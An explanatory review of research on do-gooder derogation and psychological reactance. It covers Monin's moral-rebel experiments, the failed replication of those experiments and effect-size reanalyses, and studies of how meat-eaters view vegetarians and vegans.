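# Do-Gooder Derogation and Reactance to Moral Advocacy

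## What are do-gooder derogation and psychological reactance?

People who act on a moral principle that most others do not follow, such as vegans or conscientious objectors, often attract irritation along with respect, and messages promoting such principles often meet resistance. Social psychologists offer two main explanations. Do-gooder derogation means putting down people who depart from the majority on moral grounds, and researchers trace it to the suspicion that such people look down on everyone else. Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that seems under threat. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of reactance in 1966, some forty years before the research on do-gooders.

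Suppose a dinner guest declines the lamb and, when the host asks why, says she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. Another guest, an omnivore (a person who eats meat), may expect her to think he is a worse person than she is, even though she hasn't said so. Psychologists call this expectation anticipated moral reproach. He can make it bother him less through do-gooder derogation, which here means deciding that she is sanctimonious, naive or probably a hypocrite. Psychological reactance occurs if he is instead bothered by pressure on a choice he regards as his own and defends that choice, perhaps by arguing or taking more lamb.

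Small changes to the dinner example show that pressure and perceived moral judgment can occur separately. If the guest quietly passes the dish along and asks nothing of anyone, she exerts almost no pressure, but the omnivore can still infer that she judges him morally. If his doctor orders him to give up red meat, he faces a lot of pressure without any judgment of his character. Most real advocacy involves some pressure and some implied judgment.

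### Who counts as a do-gooder

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin define do-gooders as individuals or groups who deviate from the majority and give morality as their reason. Do-gooders don't have to be right under this definition, or even sincere, since the people who put them down may know nothing of their real motives. A guest who avoids meat on medical advice doesn't qualify, although Minson and Monin note that health has become so moralized in America that "healthier-than-thou" can sting in much the same way.

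Defined this way, the category is not tied to any political side. Minson and Monin list drinking alcohol, driving an SUV, using disposable diapers, attending religious services and living together before marriage as things that some people moralize and others do not. The category also includes causes whose merits are unsettled, such as AI moral status, which an AI system has if its interests count morally for its own sake. Someone who refused on principle to mistreat a chatbot would be a do-gooder in this sense whether or not chatbots have any interests.

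"Moral rebel" is a narrower term than "do-gooder" and means someone who refuses, on principle, to do what others in the same situation do. An employee who won't sign a misleading report after her colleagues have signed it is a rebel, for example, but a vegan you have only read about in a newspaper is hardly one, despite being a do-gooder. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) studied reactions to moral rebels in the laboratory.

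### Why another person's principle stings

The dinner guest thinks that eating lamb is wrong, and moral claims, unlike tastes, apply to everyone. Minson and Monin argue from this that someone who bases a choice on morality implicitly indicts everyone who chooses differently, whether or not she means to, and even if the morality of her choice is debatable.

The inference that a moral act implies a judgment of people who don't do the same is sound for duties but weaker for acts that go beyond duty. Someone who donates a kidney to a stranger need not believe that everyone who keeps both kidneys is doing wrong. The donor may still make them feel inferior, but explaining that requires a broader theory than the logic of moral claims.

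In *Holier than me*, Monin (2007) started from research on social comparison, the habit of judging oneself against others, which Leon Festinger had set out in 1954. Festinger distinguished comparing opinions (am I right?) from comparing abilities (am I good at this?). Monin argued that morality is a hybrid of the two, because a moral person has to know what is right and have the will to do it. Someone whose friend spends her evenings at a soup kitchen can therefore think that volunteering may be the right thing to do, or that the friend manages to do far more than they do.

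Monin derived three threats from this. Moral inferiority is the experience of coming off worse by a standard that both people accept. It threatens a person's moral self-image, the view of oneself as a good person, which most people value more than their view of themselves as clever or capable. Moral confusion is the suspicion that one has been wrong about what the standard is. The do-gooder may have revealed a choice that others had never noticed. For example, an omnivore who has eaten lamb since childhood never decided to, but now it looks as though he did.

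Anticipated moral reproach, which Monin thought perhaps the most important of the three, concerns the other person's opinion rather than one's own. People can criticize a footballer without claiming to play as well, but reproaching someone morally implies that one's own conduct is at least as good. The imagined critic therefore seems conceited as well as critical, and the omnivore can resent her without conceding anything. Monin's example is an SUV driver who doesn't see fuel consumption as a moral matter at all but still resents the perceived smugness of people in hybrid cars. Monin expected reproach to operate in more cases than inferiority or confusion because only those two require some recognition that the do-gooder may have a point.

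Chung, Russell and Hepper (2026) studied how meat-eaters respond to online criticism. In their first study, with 307 participants, criticism of the meat-eaters' morality produced more defensiveness (sensitivity, derogation, avoidance) than criticism of their competence. This fits Monin's claim that people are sensitive about their morality. But the criticism was explicit, so the study cannot show that people feel reproached by someone who has said nothing.

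Monin also described three defences, each suited to cases where the previous one fails. The first is suspicion, which means denying the guest's virtue by claiming that she is showing off or that her friends talked her into it. If she is too plainly sincere for that, the second is trivialization, which means granting that she means well but portraying her as weak, silly or ignorant of how the world works. If she has just made a sacrifice for her principles, so that nobody can credibly call her weak either, people can still dislike her without having to give a reason. In 2007 Monin used "do-gooder derogation" only for trivialization. Minson and Monin later used it for putting down morally motivated people in general, which is the more useful sense.

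The theory's main weakness is that, with three threats and three defences, it can accommodate nearly any unfriendly reaction. But it does make testable predictions about who will react and when. Dislike should grow with the amount of reproach a person expects. It should be stronger in people whose own conduct is in question than in bystanders. Self-affirmation, which means reflecting on a personal trait or value that one considers important, should reduce it, because a person with a secure moral self-image has less to defend.

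The theory allows that goodness does not always annoy people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people to recall witnessing humanity's better nature, and they described what he called elevation, a warm feeling that makes people want to do good themselves. Monin accepted this but pointed out that asking people for moving memories makes them likely to report some. Distance probably matters too. Research on social comparison suggests that people similar to us threaten us most, while we can dismiss someone vastly better as irrelevant to our own case.

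### How reactance works

Brehm's theory is general, not specific to morality. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four steps. First, a person has a freedom, which is something they know they can do and feel capable of doing. Second, something threatens or removes that freedom. A ban removes it, while an attempt at persuasion only threatens it. A favour can also threaten it by creating pressure to return the favour. Third, the threat arouses reactance, which is stronger when the threat is severe, when the other person plainly intends to persuade, or when no other freedom would meet the same need. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

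People can restore a threatened freedom in several ways. The most direct is to do what was forbidden, which Brehm called the boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite American college students below the legal age who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also watch or encourage others engaging in the forbidden behavior, or come to want it more themselves. Or they can become hostile towards whoever made the threat, which relieves some of the discomfort.

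Through this last route, reactance can also give omnivores a low opinion of the dinner guest. If an experiment finds only that omnivores dislike her, it doesn't show whether they felt judged or felt pushed. To find out, researchers have to measure or vary those feelings.

An early experiment comes close to isolating reactance. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, recruited 99 female students at Duke University and analysed the data of 90. Each student first rated her opinions on 31-point scales. She was then told that she would write five short essays and that another student would choose which side she had to argue on some or all of them. The critical topic was whether federal aid to church-run schools should stop. Each student received a note, supposedly from the other student but actually from the experimenter, that favoured the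 side she already held. In the control group, the sender politely expressed a preference for that side, if that was all right. In the two threat groups, the sender announced a decision for both of them. Half of the students in the threat groups expected such orders on all five topics, and the other half on the first topic only.

After the polite note, students moved an average of 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who expected one order moved 0.27 points away from it, a change that was not statistically distinguishable from the control group's. Those who expected five orders moved 4.17 points away. Being ordered to argue for a view they had held a few minutes earlier made them retreat from it. Moral reproach is unlikely to explain this, since the sender appeared to agree with them.

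Sensenig and Brehm thought a result this strong was unusual. Outside the laboratory, they reasoned, a message also carries information and perhaps authority, so reactance will more often weaken persuasion than reverse it. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, add that the idea of reactance as a motivational state is still largely a theoretical assumption, since researchers who try to measure the state directly mostly record anger and counter-arguing.

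The two accounts suggest different remedies for advocates. An advocate can use a blaming frame, which presents a harm as the audience's fault ("you pay for this every time you buy chicken"), or an absolving frame, which presents the same harm as something others have hidden from them ("the industry makes sure you never see this"). The absolving frame should reduce anticipated reproach because it puts the fault elsewhere. It is less clear whether it reduces reactance, because the audience is still being asked to give up chicken.

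### Disliking, disagreeing and doing

The omnivore at the dinner can respond in three ways that are easy to confuse. He can dislike the guest, reject her claim that killing animals for food is wrong, or change how much meat he eats, whether to less or more. None of these guarantees the others. Monin ended his 2007 paper by suggesting that a threatening comparison may make people unhappier and also make them try harder to be good. If so, the omnivore would dislike the guest but still eat less meat because of her.

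A message backfires if it moves its audience away from the position it argues for, compared with no message. An appeal that irritates everyone but persuades a few has not backfired, nor has one that persuades less than a gentler version would have. Even Sensenig and Brehm's experiment does not quite meet this standard, because the students moved away from their own starting point but there was no comparison group that received no note.

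To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers often report an effect size called *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group, so the two groups still overlap a great deal.

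In Sensenig and Brehm's study, for example, the control group and the group that expected five orders differed by 5.54 points in attitude change (1.37 plus 4.17). The pooled standard deviation was about 6.2, so *d* is roughly 0.9, a large effect. The students also rated how much they liked the note's sender, averaging 22.9 in the control group and 21.4 in the group that expected five orders. The pooled standard deviation for these ratings was about 4.7, so *d* is about 0.33.

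Sensenig and Brehm correctly reported that the difference in liking was not statistically significant, and judged it unlikely that dislike of the sender explained the change in attitudes. Attitudes did change much more than liking. But with 30 students in each group, a *d* of 0.33 is compatible with anything from a slight increase in liking to a large drop, so the experiment cannot rule out that the orders made the sender less popular.

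## What did the first experiments on moral rebels find, and do they replicate?

If people resent moral rebels because they expect to be judged, those who did what the rebel refused to do should resent him more than bystanders do. Monin and colleagues designed their 2008 experiments to test this prediction, using requests that might leave people uneasy about having complied.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who checks published experiments for signs that their results won't replicate, reviewed all four studies in *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* on his blog, Replication Index. The figures below for the original studies come from his review.

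### The same rebel, seen by participants and observers

In Study 1, some students agreed to make a speech against their own opinion. The experimenters didn't force them, so they were responsible for the choice. These students then rated another person, who had either made such a speech too or refused on principle. A separate group of observers rated the same people without having made a speech. Monin and colleagues dropped ten of the 70 participants who had become suspicious, which left about 15 in each of the four groups.

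Observers liked the rebel more than the obedient person, with average ratings of 0.90 and 0.07 on a scale that included negative numbers. Students who had made the speech liked the obedient person more, rating the obedient person 0.59 and the rebel −0.50. The *p*-values were .03 and .02. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05.

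Schimmack prints the last of those averages as 0.50, but it must be −0.50. At 0.50, the two averages would be only 0.09 apart, far too close for the effect size he reports, a *d* of 1.19. The interaction test, which checks whether the gap between rebel and obedient person differs between the two kinds of rater, confirms the error. It gave F(1,56) = 11.00, where a larger F means stronger evidence of a difference. The averages produce that figure with −0.50, but only about 2.5 with 0.50.

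Studies 2 to 4 used a different task. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the version in Study 4. Participants imagined that a burglary had just happened and read about three suspects. Two were white men, and the third, Steven Jones, was a black man with a criminal record and no alibi. The experimenters had written the descriptions to make Jones the obvious choice. After naming a suspect, each participant saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who was either an obedient person who had picked Jones or a rebel who had written "I refuse to make a choice here" and called the task offensive for making a black man the obvious suspect. Participants then rated how much they respected this person and how much they would like to work with him and have him as a friend.

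Study 2 compared people who had already accused Jones with observers, who did the task only after rating the other person. Monin and colleagues analysed 49 of 56 participants, leaving out some who had picked a white suspect. People who had accused Jones preferred the obedient person (0.50 against −0.67) and observers preferred the rebel (0.98 against 0.12). Neither gap was significant on its own (*p* = .10 and .21), but the interaction was (*p* = .04). This is evidence that the two groups' preferences differed, but only weak evidence that people who had accused Jones disliked the rebel, which the paper's abstract states as a finding.

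The reversal matters to the theory because participants and observers judged the same rebel. Observers leaned in his favour, but they should have disliked him too if he came across as rude or preachy, or if people simply dislike anyone who goes against the group. Having complied must therefore change how people see the rebel, and the theory's explanation is that he makes the participants' own choice look bad. Psychological reactance fits less well, since the rebel objected to the task and didn't press anyone to change their answer.

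But complying changes more than a person's moral standing. Someone who has studied the descriptions and picked Jones may sincerely believe that Jones is the most likely burglar and that the rebel misunderstood the exercise. He may also want to look consistent to the experimenter. The 2008 design can't separate these explanations from feeling judged by the rebel, and O'Connor and Monin returned to them in 2016.

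### Did participants expect the rebel to reject them?

Study 3 repeated the line-up with 132 men and added questions about what the other man would think of the participant. Monin and colleagues dropped two men who were suspicious and 13 who had accused a white suspect, leaving 117. Among those who had accused Jones, the obedient man averaged 1.63 and the rebel 0.53 (*d* = 0.61, *p* = .02). Observers showed no significant preference, but they must have leaned towards the rebel for the interaction to be as large as it was, F(1,113) = 5.58.

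The rebel's average was above zero here, so if zero means indifference, these men were lukewarm towards the rebel, not hostile. Study 3 also excluded 13 men who accused a white suspect, all from the group that did the task, since the observers never did it. Excluding them makes sense because the theory concerns people who complied. But men who were reluctant to accuse Jones may also have been the most likely to sympathize with the rebel, so removing them from only one group could have produced part of the difference.

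Monin and colleagues used the new questions to test for mediation, which means that a third measurement accounts for the link between two others. Mediation here requires that the rebel's form makes participants expect more rejection than the obedient person's form does, that participants who expect more rejection like the other man less, and that the effect of the form on liking shrinks once the analysis holds expected rejection constant. They reported that expected rejection mediated the dislike. As Minson and Monin later put it, participants thought the rebel would not like someone who had accused the black suspect.

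This fits the theory, but the test is weaker than it sounds. Participants answered these questions after rating the other man. Someone who has just given the rebel a low rating may assume that the feeling is mutual, in which case the dislike produces the expected rejection rather than resulting from it. The experimenters varied which form participants saw but didn't vary how much rejection participants expected. Expecting not to be liked is also broader than anticipated moral reproach, since people can expect a stranger to dislike them without thinking he considers them immoral.

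### What happened when participants first wrote about their own good qualities

Study 4 came closer to a causal test of the mechanism. All the students first did the line-up task. Before seeing the other person's form, one group did a self-affirmation exercise, writing for eight minutes about a recent time when they had shown a quality or value that mattered to them and had felt good about themselves. The rest listed what they had eaten recently. Everyone in the self-affirmation group then saw the rebel's form, while the others saw either the rebel's form or the obedient person's.

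Monin and colleagues recruited 79 students and analysed 67 of them. Nineteen rated the obedient person, 29 rated the rebel after listing food, and 19 rated the rebel after writing the essay. The students who had listed food liked the rebel much less than the first group liked the obedient person (*d* = 0.96, *p* = .001). Those who had written the essay liked the rebel much more than the food-listing group did (*d* = 1.30), which put him at least level with the obedient person. The three groups differed significantly overall (F(2,64) = 10.17, *p* = .0001).

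These effects are large and hard to explain if participants simply thought the rebel was wrong. Writing about their own loyalty or generosity gave them no new information about the burglary, so it should have mattered only if the rebel threatened their moral self-image.

However, Study 4 lacked a fourth group that wrote the essay and then rated the obedient person. The essay may have put students in a better mood and made them more generous towards everyone, and this group would have shown whether the obedient person's ratings rose too. The study also had no observers.

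In *From Sucker to Saint* (2008), Jordan and Monin used the same remedy against a different threat. In their first experiment, participants who completed a tedious task and then saw someone else quit it rated themselves as more moral than the quitter, but those who only did the task or only saw the other person quit did not. Before meeting the quitter in the second experiment, participants thought about a personal quality they valued, and the effect disappeared.

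The quitter had made no moral claim, and the threat was that the participant looked foolish for having stayed. These experiments therefore support the general idea that people turn to moral judgment when someone else's choice reflects badly on their own. But they also weaken the case for anticipated moral reproach as the specific explanation. If self-affirmation also helps people who merely feel foolish, its success in Study 4 doesn't prove that participants felt morally judged. They may have felt naive for not noticing that the task was biased.

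### The Open Science Collaboration's attempt at Study 4

The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, tried to repeat 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. In 2015, it reported that only 36% of the 97 attempts to reproduce a significant result had succeeded. Its rules favoured the last study in each article, which in this case was Study 4.

A copy of the project's data table on R-universe, a website for statistical software, lists Taylor Holubar and Michael Frank of Stanford University as the replicators and dates their work from January to March 2012. They ran the study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 117 people and kept 75 after exclusions. Of these, 20 rated the obedient person, 28 rated the rebel after listing food, and 27 rated the rebel after a self-affirmation task. The three groups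 did not differ significantly (F(2,72) = 1.97, *p* = .147). Group membership explained about 5% of the variation in liking, compared with 24% in the original. The project recorded the replication as a failure.

But the overall test combines two predictions, that people who comply like the rebel less and that self-affirmation removes the difference. On the first, participants who had listed food still rated the rebel lower than the obedient person (0.27 versus 0.98, *p* = .097). The effect (*d* of about 0.47) was roughly half the size of the one in Study 4. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.1 to 1.05, so it includes both zero and the original effect.

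Schimmack blames the sample size. Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result if the effect is real. Holubar had calculated that 54 people would give 95% power, but this assumed an effect as large as Study 4's, which was larger than those in Studies 2 and 3. If the true *d* is 0.5, comparing 20 people with 28 gives a significant result only about 40% of the time. Schimmack suggested that 50 people per group would give 80% power for a *d* of 0.4, but by the standard two-sided calculation, 50 per group gives only about 50% power, and 80% takes about 100 per group.

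In his response, which Schimmack quotes, Monin complained that the replicators called their methods "virtually identical" to the original although they had replaced an eight-minute essay in the laboratory with a short online question. He said that nobody had consulted him about the design, even though he and Holubar were both at Stanford.

The replication data support his point about the essay. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, reports that the median essay was 112 words long in the original study and 29 words in the replication. An exercise that short may not have affirmed anything. She also notes that the other person, who was supposed to be a peer, was a fellow student of the same age in the original, but in the replication the median age gap between participant and "peer" was 15 years.

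The essay problem can't explain everything, because everyone whose ratings were used to compare the obedient person with the rebel had listed food. If the rebel's disadvantage in that comparison really was smaller than in the original, the age gap is a more plausible explanation, since people may feel less threatened by someone unlike themselves. Nobody can remove these problems from the data afterwards. Bressan accepts that such explanations remain unproven and that the original finding may be a false positive.

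### How suspicious are the original results?

Schimmack also criticized the original paper. Even when an effect is real, *p*-values should vary widely from one small study to the next. If several fall just below .05, the researchers may have tried different analyses until the results were significant, or left out studies with nonsignificant results. Schimmack tested for this by converting each *p*-value into a z-score. Chance alone should give a set of z-scores a variance of at least 1, so a much lower variance is a warning sign.

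The two comparisons in Study 1, with *p*-values of .03 and .02, gave a variance of 0.025. Two results this similar would occur by chance about one time in eight, which Schimmack acknowledged could easily be luck. He reported stronger evidence after adding the comparisons from Study 2 (four results, *p* = .033) and Study 3 (six results, *p* = .049), but he appears to have miscalculated both probabilities. The standard test multiplies the variance by the number of results minus one before looking up the probability. This step makes no difference with two results, but with four or six it raises the probabilities above .10.

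Schimmack also estimated the power of the line-up studies from their own results, at 0.50 for Study 2, 0.63 for Study 3 and 0.87 for Study 4. He counted all three as successes, which was generous for Study 2, where *p* was .10. If his estimates are right, all three would succeed about 27% of the time (0.50 × 0.63 × 0.87). He concluded that results like these are unlikely without questionable research practices. His corrected numbers don't support a charge that strong, but they do give good reason to expect the original effects to be too large, because small studies that reach significance usually overestimate the effect.

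### One failed replication or two?

The FORRT atlas, a database of replication attempts, lists two replications of Monin and colleagues and marks both as failed. One is by the Open Science Collaboration. The other is from *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), which covers 176 replications by students in a Stanford graduate methods class between 2011 and 2022. A quick reading of the atlas suggests that two teams repeated the experiment and neither reproduced the original result.

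The two entries probably report the same data. Frank co-wrote the 2023 paper and is also the senior replicator in the Open Science Collaboration's table. Students in the class had ten weeks to repeat a published study, usually on Mechanical Turk, and Holubar's replication ran on Mechanical Turk at Stanford from 1 January to 15 March 2012. The table lists exactly the same dates for a replication of a different paper, also with Frank as senior author, so the two look like projects from one term's class.

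The evidence that the two records describe the same replication is circumstantial. Boyce and colleagues present their collection as a new dataset, and a different student could have repeated the experiment in another year. Until someone compares the records, it is safer to count them as one failed replication.

Their collection is still useful for comparison. Across the studies where they could compare effect sizes, the median fell from 0.61 in the originals to 0.28 in the replications. Replications that moved a laboratory study online, as Holubar's did, succeeded less often. A drop from 0.96 to 0.47 is therefore typical for this kind of project, whatever the cause.

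### What the original and replication data support together

The table compares the rebel with the obedient person in all five samples. A positive *d* in the middle column means people who had complied preferred the obedient person, while a positive *d* in the last column means observers preferred the rebel.

| Sample | People analysed | Raters who had complied | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (speech) | 60 | *d* = 1.19, *p* = .02 | *d* = 0.72, *p* = .03 |
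| Study 2 (line-up) | 49 | *d* = 0.71, *p* = .10 | *d* = 0.53, *p* = .21 |
| Study 3 (line-up) | 117 | *d* = 0.61, *p* = .02 | *d* = 0.27, *p* = .33 |
| Study 4 (line-up) | 67 | *d* = 0.96, *p* = .001 | none |
| Replication of Study 4 | 75 | *d* ≈ 0.47, *p* = .097 | none |

People who had complied rated the rebel lower in every sample, including the one that counts as a failed replication. Averaging the four line-up samples, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a *d* of about 0.67 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 1.0). Three of those four samples come from a single published paper, so the true effect is probably smaller, perhaps 0.5 or less, though it is unlikely to be zero.

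The reversal is less well supported. Observers significantly preferred the rebel only in Study 1, and their preference was smallest in Study 3, the largest of the experiments. Studies 1 to 3 consistently found that observers and people who had complied reacted differently to the rebel. Holubar's replication had no observers, so it didn't test this.

Later work on consumers found a similar split. *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (2018) compared reactions to people who gave moral reasons for a sustainable choice and people who gave self-interested ones. Participants whose own behaviour was in question judged the moral innovators more harshly, while uninvolved participants rated them more favourably. This makes it more plausible that the original difference was real, though the study didn't repeat the line-up experiment.

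Self-affirmation has the weakest support relative to how much the theory relies on it. The direct evidence comes from the 19 students who wrote the essay in Study 4. The replication didn't confirm the result, but it hardly tested the idea because its essays were only 29 words long. A proper test would need about 100 people per group, the full eight-minute essay, and the group that Study 4 left out, who would write the essay and then rate the obedient person.

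## Do meat-eaters disparage vegetarians and vegans because they expect to be judged?

Meat-eaters expect vegetarians to look down on them, and those who expect it most tend to describe vegetarians most negatively. The evidence that the expectation causes the negativity is weaker, and comes mainly from one experiment with a fairly small effect.

That experiment is in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, in which Minson and Monin moved from moral rebels in the laboratory to vegetarians, a group most people have met. This had two advantages. First, vegetarians are real, whereas critics could dismiss the man who refused to name a burglar as an invention of the experimenters. Second, most people have eaten meat since early childhood and, Minson and Monin assumed, feel little unease about it. Students who accuse a black suspect may already feel uneasy before they hear of the rebel, in which case he only reminds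 them of that unease. Minson and Monin also asked directly about anticipated moral reproach, whereas the 2008 experiments asked only whether the rebel would like the participant.

### How large a moral gap do meat-eaters imagine?

Study 1 was a one-page survey of 52 students in an introductory psychology class. Minson and Monin left out five vegetarians and analysed the other 47. The students rated the morality of themselves, vegetarians and non-vegetarians on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), with 0 as average. They also estimated the ratings most vegetarians would give, including how vegetarians would rate the student after seeing what he or she normally ate.

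| Who the rating is about | Students' own rating | Rating they expected from vegetarians |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarians | 0.53 | 2.02 |
| Non-vegetarians | 0.21 | −0.87 |
| The student personally | 1.60 | −0.47 |

The students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than non-vegetarians, by 0.32 points, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points, nine times as large. Much of that gap comes from expecting vegetarians to rate themselves highly, which isn't much of an accusation because the students also rated themselves highly, at 1.60. It is more telling that they expected vegetarians to rate ordinary meat-eaters at −0.87, which is worse than average.

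After these ratings, the students wrote down three words that came to mind when they thought about vegetarians. Five judges then rated each word from extremely negative to extremely positive. Almost half of the students (47%) had written at least one negative word. The negative words were nearly always about character ("annoying", "crazy") and rarely about physical weakness ("pale"). The most common word overall was "healthy", which came up 11 times, followed by "hippie" or "hippies" with nine. Only eight of the 130 words directly describe a superior attitude: "preachy" and "self-righteous" twice each, and "judgmental", "arrogant", "conceited" and "pretentious" once each.

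The 47% could easily be too high. Minson and Monin counted a word as negative if its average rating was even slightly below neutral, so "picky", "strict" and "vegan" qualified. The students had also just answered several questions about what they imagined vegetarians think of them, which should have made their words more negative if the theory is right.

Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior to non-vegetarians wrote more negative words (*r* = −.52). A correlation, or *r*, ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and this one is strong for social psychology. But the sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −.27 to −.70. The correlation was −.41 when the question was how superior vegetarians would feel to the student personally.

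As with expected rejection in the rebel experiments, the dislike may have come first. The two measures also overlap, since a student who writes "self-righteous" has in effect said that vegetarians feel morally superior. Few of the words students wrote overlap this directly, but in a sample of fewer than 50, a handful of students can account for much of a correlation.

### Does thinking about the judgement make ratings worse?

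In Study 2, Minson and Monin tested causation by changing the order of the questions. They gave 255 non-vegetarian students a two-page questionnaire. One randomly chosen group first rated their own morality and that of non-vegetarians, and estimated how vegetarians would rate both. They then rated vegetarians on ten traits, such as kind or mean and stupid or intelligent. The other group rated the traits first, and neither group received any new information about vegetarians.

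Minson and Monin averaged nine of the traits, leaving out "religious" because it wasn't clear whether being religious counts as good or bad. On the resulting scale from 1 to 7, where higher means worse, students who first thought about being judged gave vegetarians 3.79. The others gave them 3.62 (*p* < .02). The pooled standard deviation was about 0.52, so:

*d* = (3.79 − 3.62) / 0.52 ≈ 0.33

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.57. An effect size of 0.33 means that the average student in the first group rated vegetarians more harshly than about 63% of the second group did. Both groups' averages are on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, 4, so thinking about vegetarians' judgement made students a little less positive about them on average, rather than negative.

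The two groups expected about the same amount of reproach, so the order of the questions changed what the students had in mind without changing what they believed. Testing the theory requires this comparison. The experiment also confirmed, with five times as many people, that meat-eaters expect vegetarians to think poorly of them. These students rated themselves at 1.24 and thought vegetarians would rate them at −0.54.

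The trait index is a weaker part of the design. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a scale, was .62, and researchers usually want at least .70. The index was unlikely to be very consistent because it mixes intelligence, cleanliness and body weight. Low reliability mostly adds noise, which tends to hide real effects rather than create false ones.

A bigger problem is that two of the nine traits were "judgmental" and "conceited". A student who has just worked out that vegetarians probably think him immoral has good reason to call them judgmental, even if he isn't defending himself. The average rose by 0.17, or about 1.5 points in total across the nine traits, so a rise of about 0.8 points in each of those two alone would give the same result. Minson and Monin reported only the average, so it isn't clear whether the students also came to see vegetarians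 as meaner or more stupid, which would be much better evidence of derogation.

They acknowledged that neither study compared these trait ratings or words with the same students' views of meat-eaters, so the results don't establish that students think worse of vegetarians than of anyone else. The participants were also all students, and students at one private university may know more vegetarians than most people do, or different kinds of vegetarians.

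Study 2 still seems to lack a direct replication, even though it would be cheap to run. A new study would need about 145 people per group for 80% power if the true *d* is 0.33, and nearly 600 per group if the true effect is half that size. The closest recent project is a plan to repeat a different study, published in 1997 by Paul Rozin and colleagues, on how avoiding meat turns from a preference into a moral value. Nuijten (2025) recommended the plan in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*, before anyone had collected data for it.

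### Do vegetarians judge meat-eaters as harshly as meat-eaters think?

Minson and Monin ran a follow-up survey of 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians. The meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate them at −1.14, but the vegetarians actually rated them at −0.33, a large difference (*d* of about 0.93). Minson and Monin suggested that people derogate do-gooders to pre-empt a threat that is "vastly exaggerated".

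"Vastly" may be too strong. The 43 meat-eaters in the follow-up expected harsher ratings than the students in either main study. In Study 2, the 255 students thought vegetarians would rate non-vegetarians at −0.69. The vegetarians' actual rating was −0.33, so these students exaggerated by 0.36 points, compared with 0.81 in the follow-up. Comparing separate samples is rough, but the larger group probably gives the better estimate of what meat-eaters expect.

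The vegetarians may also have softened their ratings out of politeness. Someone who thinks eating meat is seriously wrong might still hesitate to mark most of the population as immoral on a questionnaire. Even so, they rated meat-eaters below average, so meat-eaters are right that vegetarians may think less of them, though they probably overestimate how much.

### How much do omnivores dislike vegetarians and vegans?

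MacInnis and Hodson (2015), in *It ain't easy eating greens*, made comparisons that Minson and Monin had not. They surveyed American omnivores on Mechanical Turk, 278 in the first study and 280 in the second. Participants rated various groups on a ten-step "thermometer" from extremely unfavourable to extremely favourable, with a midpoint of 5.5.

| Group | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
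| Vegetarians | 6.80 | 6.65 |
| Vegans | 6.38 | 6.06 |
| Omnivores | – | 7.89 |
| Black people | 7.19 | – |
| Immigrants | 6.55 | – |
| Atheists | 6.52 | – |
| Drug addicts | 3.67 | – |
| Environmentalists | – | 7.16 |
| Feminists | – | 6.25 |
| People who avoid gluten because of coeliac disease | – | 7.99 |
| People who avoid gluten by choice | – | 5.60 |

MacInnis and Hodson concluded that omnivores view vegetarians and vegans about as negatively as several common targets of prejudice, or more so. The average ratings support this, but the comparison probably makes vegans look worse off than they are. People often hide racial prejudice from researchers, while few feel any need to hide their irritation with vegans. MacInnis and Hodson observe that negativity towards vegans is widely accepted.

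Comparing omnivores' ratings of vegetarians and vegans with their ratings of their own group gives better evidence. They rated vegetarians 1.24 points lower than their own group and vegans 1.83 points lower. If ratings varied as much as in the first study, those gaps are roughly 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. Some of the difference reflects people's ordinary preference for their own group. Vegetarians and vegans still scored above the midpoint, so "less liked" describes the result better than "disliked".

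Participants in the first study showed little practical discrimination against vegetarians and vegans. They said they would be more comfortable renting to them than to any other group in the study, rating their comfort at about 6.4 out of 7. They were as willing to hire them as Black people, and more willing to hire them than immigrants. These questions were hypothetical, but so were the thermometer ratings, which the same people gave.

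The theory of anticipated reproach does not easily explain the gluten ratings. People who avoid gluten by choice make no obvious moral claim on anyone, yet participants in the second study rated them lowest, below vegans. Unusual eating habits can therefore attract dislike without any moral threat, perhaps because omnivores see them as fussy or faddish. Some of the coolness towards vegans may be of this kind. But motive also mattered, since participants preferred vegetarians and vegans who avoided meat for their health to those who did it for animals.

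In the first study, the best predictor of low ratings was seeing vegetarianism and veganism as a threat (*r* of about −.6). Most questions on the threat scale concern culture and custom, but MacInnis and Hodson added one about whether vegetarians and vegans think they are better than meat-eaters. The scale therefore mixes anticipated reproach with attachment to tradition. People with conservative or authoritarian views also gave lower ratings, and perceived threat statistically accounted for most or all of that link.

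Expected reproach may also be only part of why men and women react differently. In a conference poster, *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019) reported that men expected more moral reproach from a vegan than women did and evaluated the vegan less favourably, which fits the theory. But in MacInnis and Hodson's first study, male omnivores gave significantly lower ratings than female omnivores only to vegetarian men (6.35 against 6.94). The difference was similar but weaker for vegan men, and there was no clear difference for vegetarian or vegan women. If men rated vegetarians and vegans lower only because they felt more judged, they should have rated the women lower too. MacInnis and Hodson instead linked the difference to sexist attitudes, which suggests that some men object to other men giving up a "manly" food.

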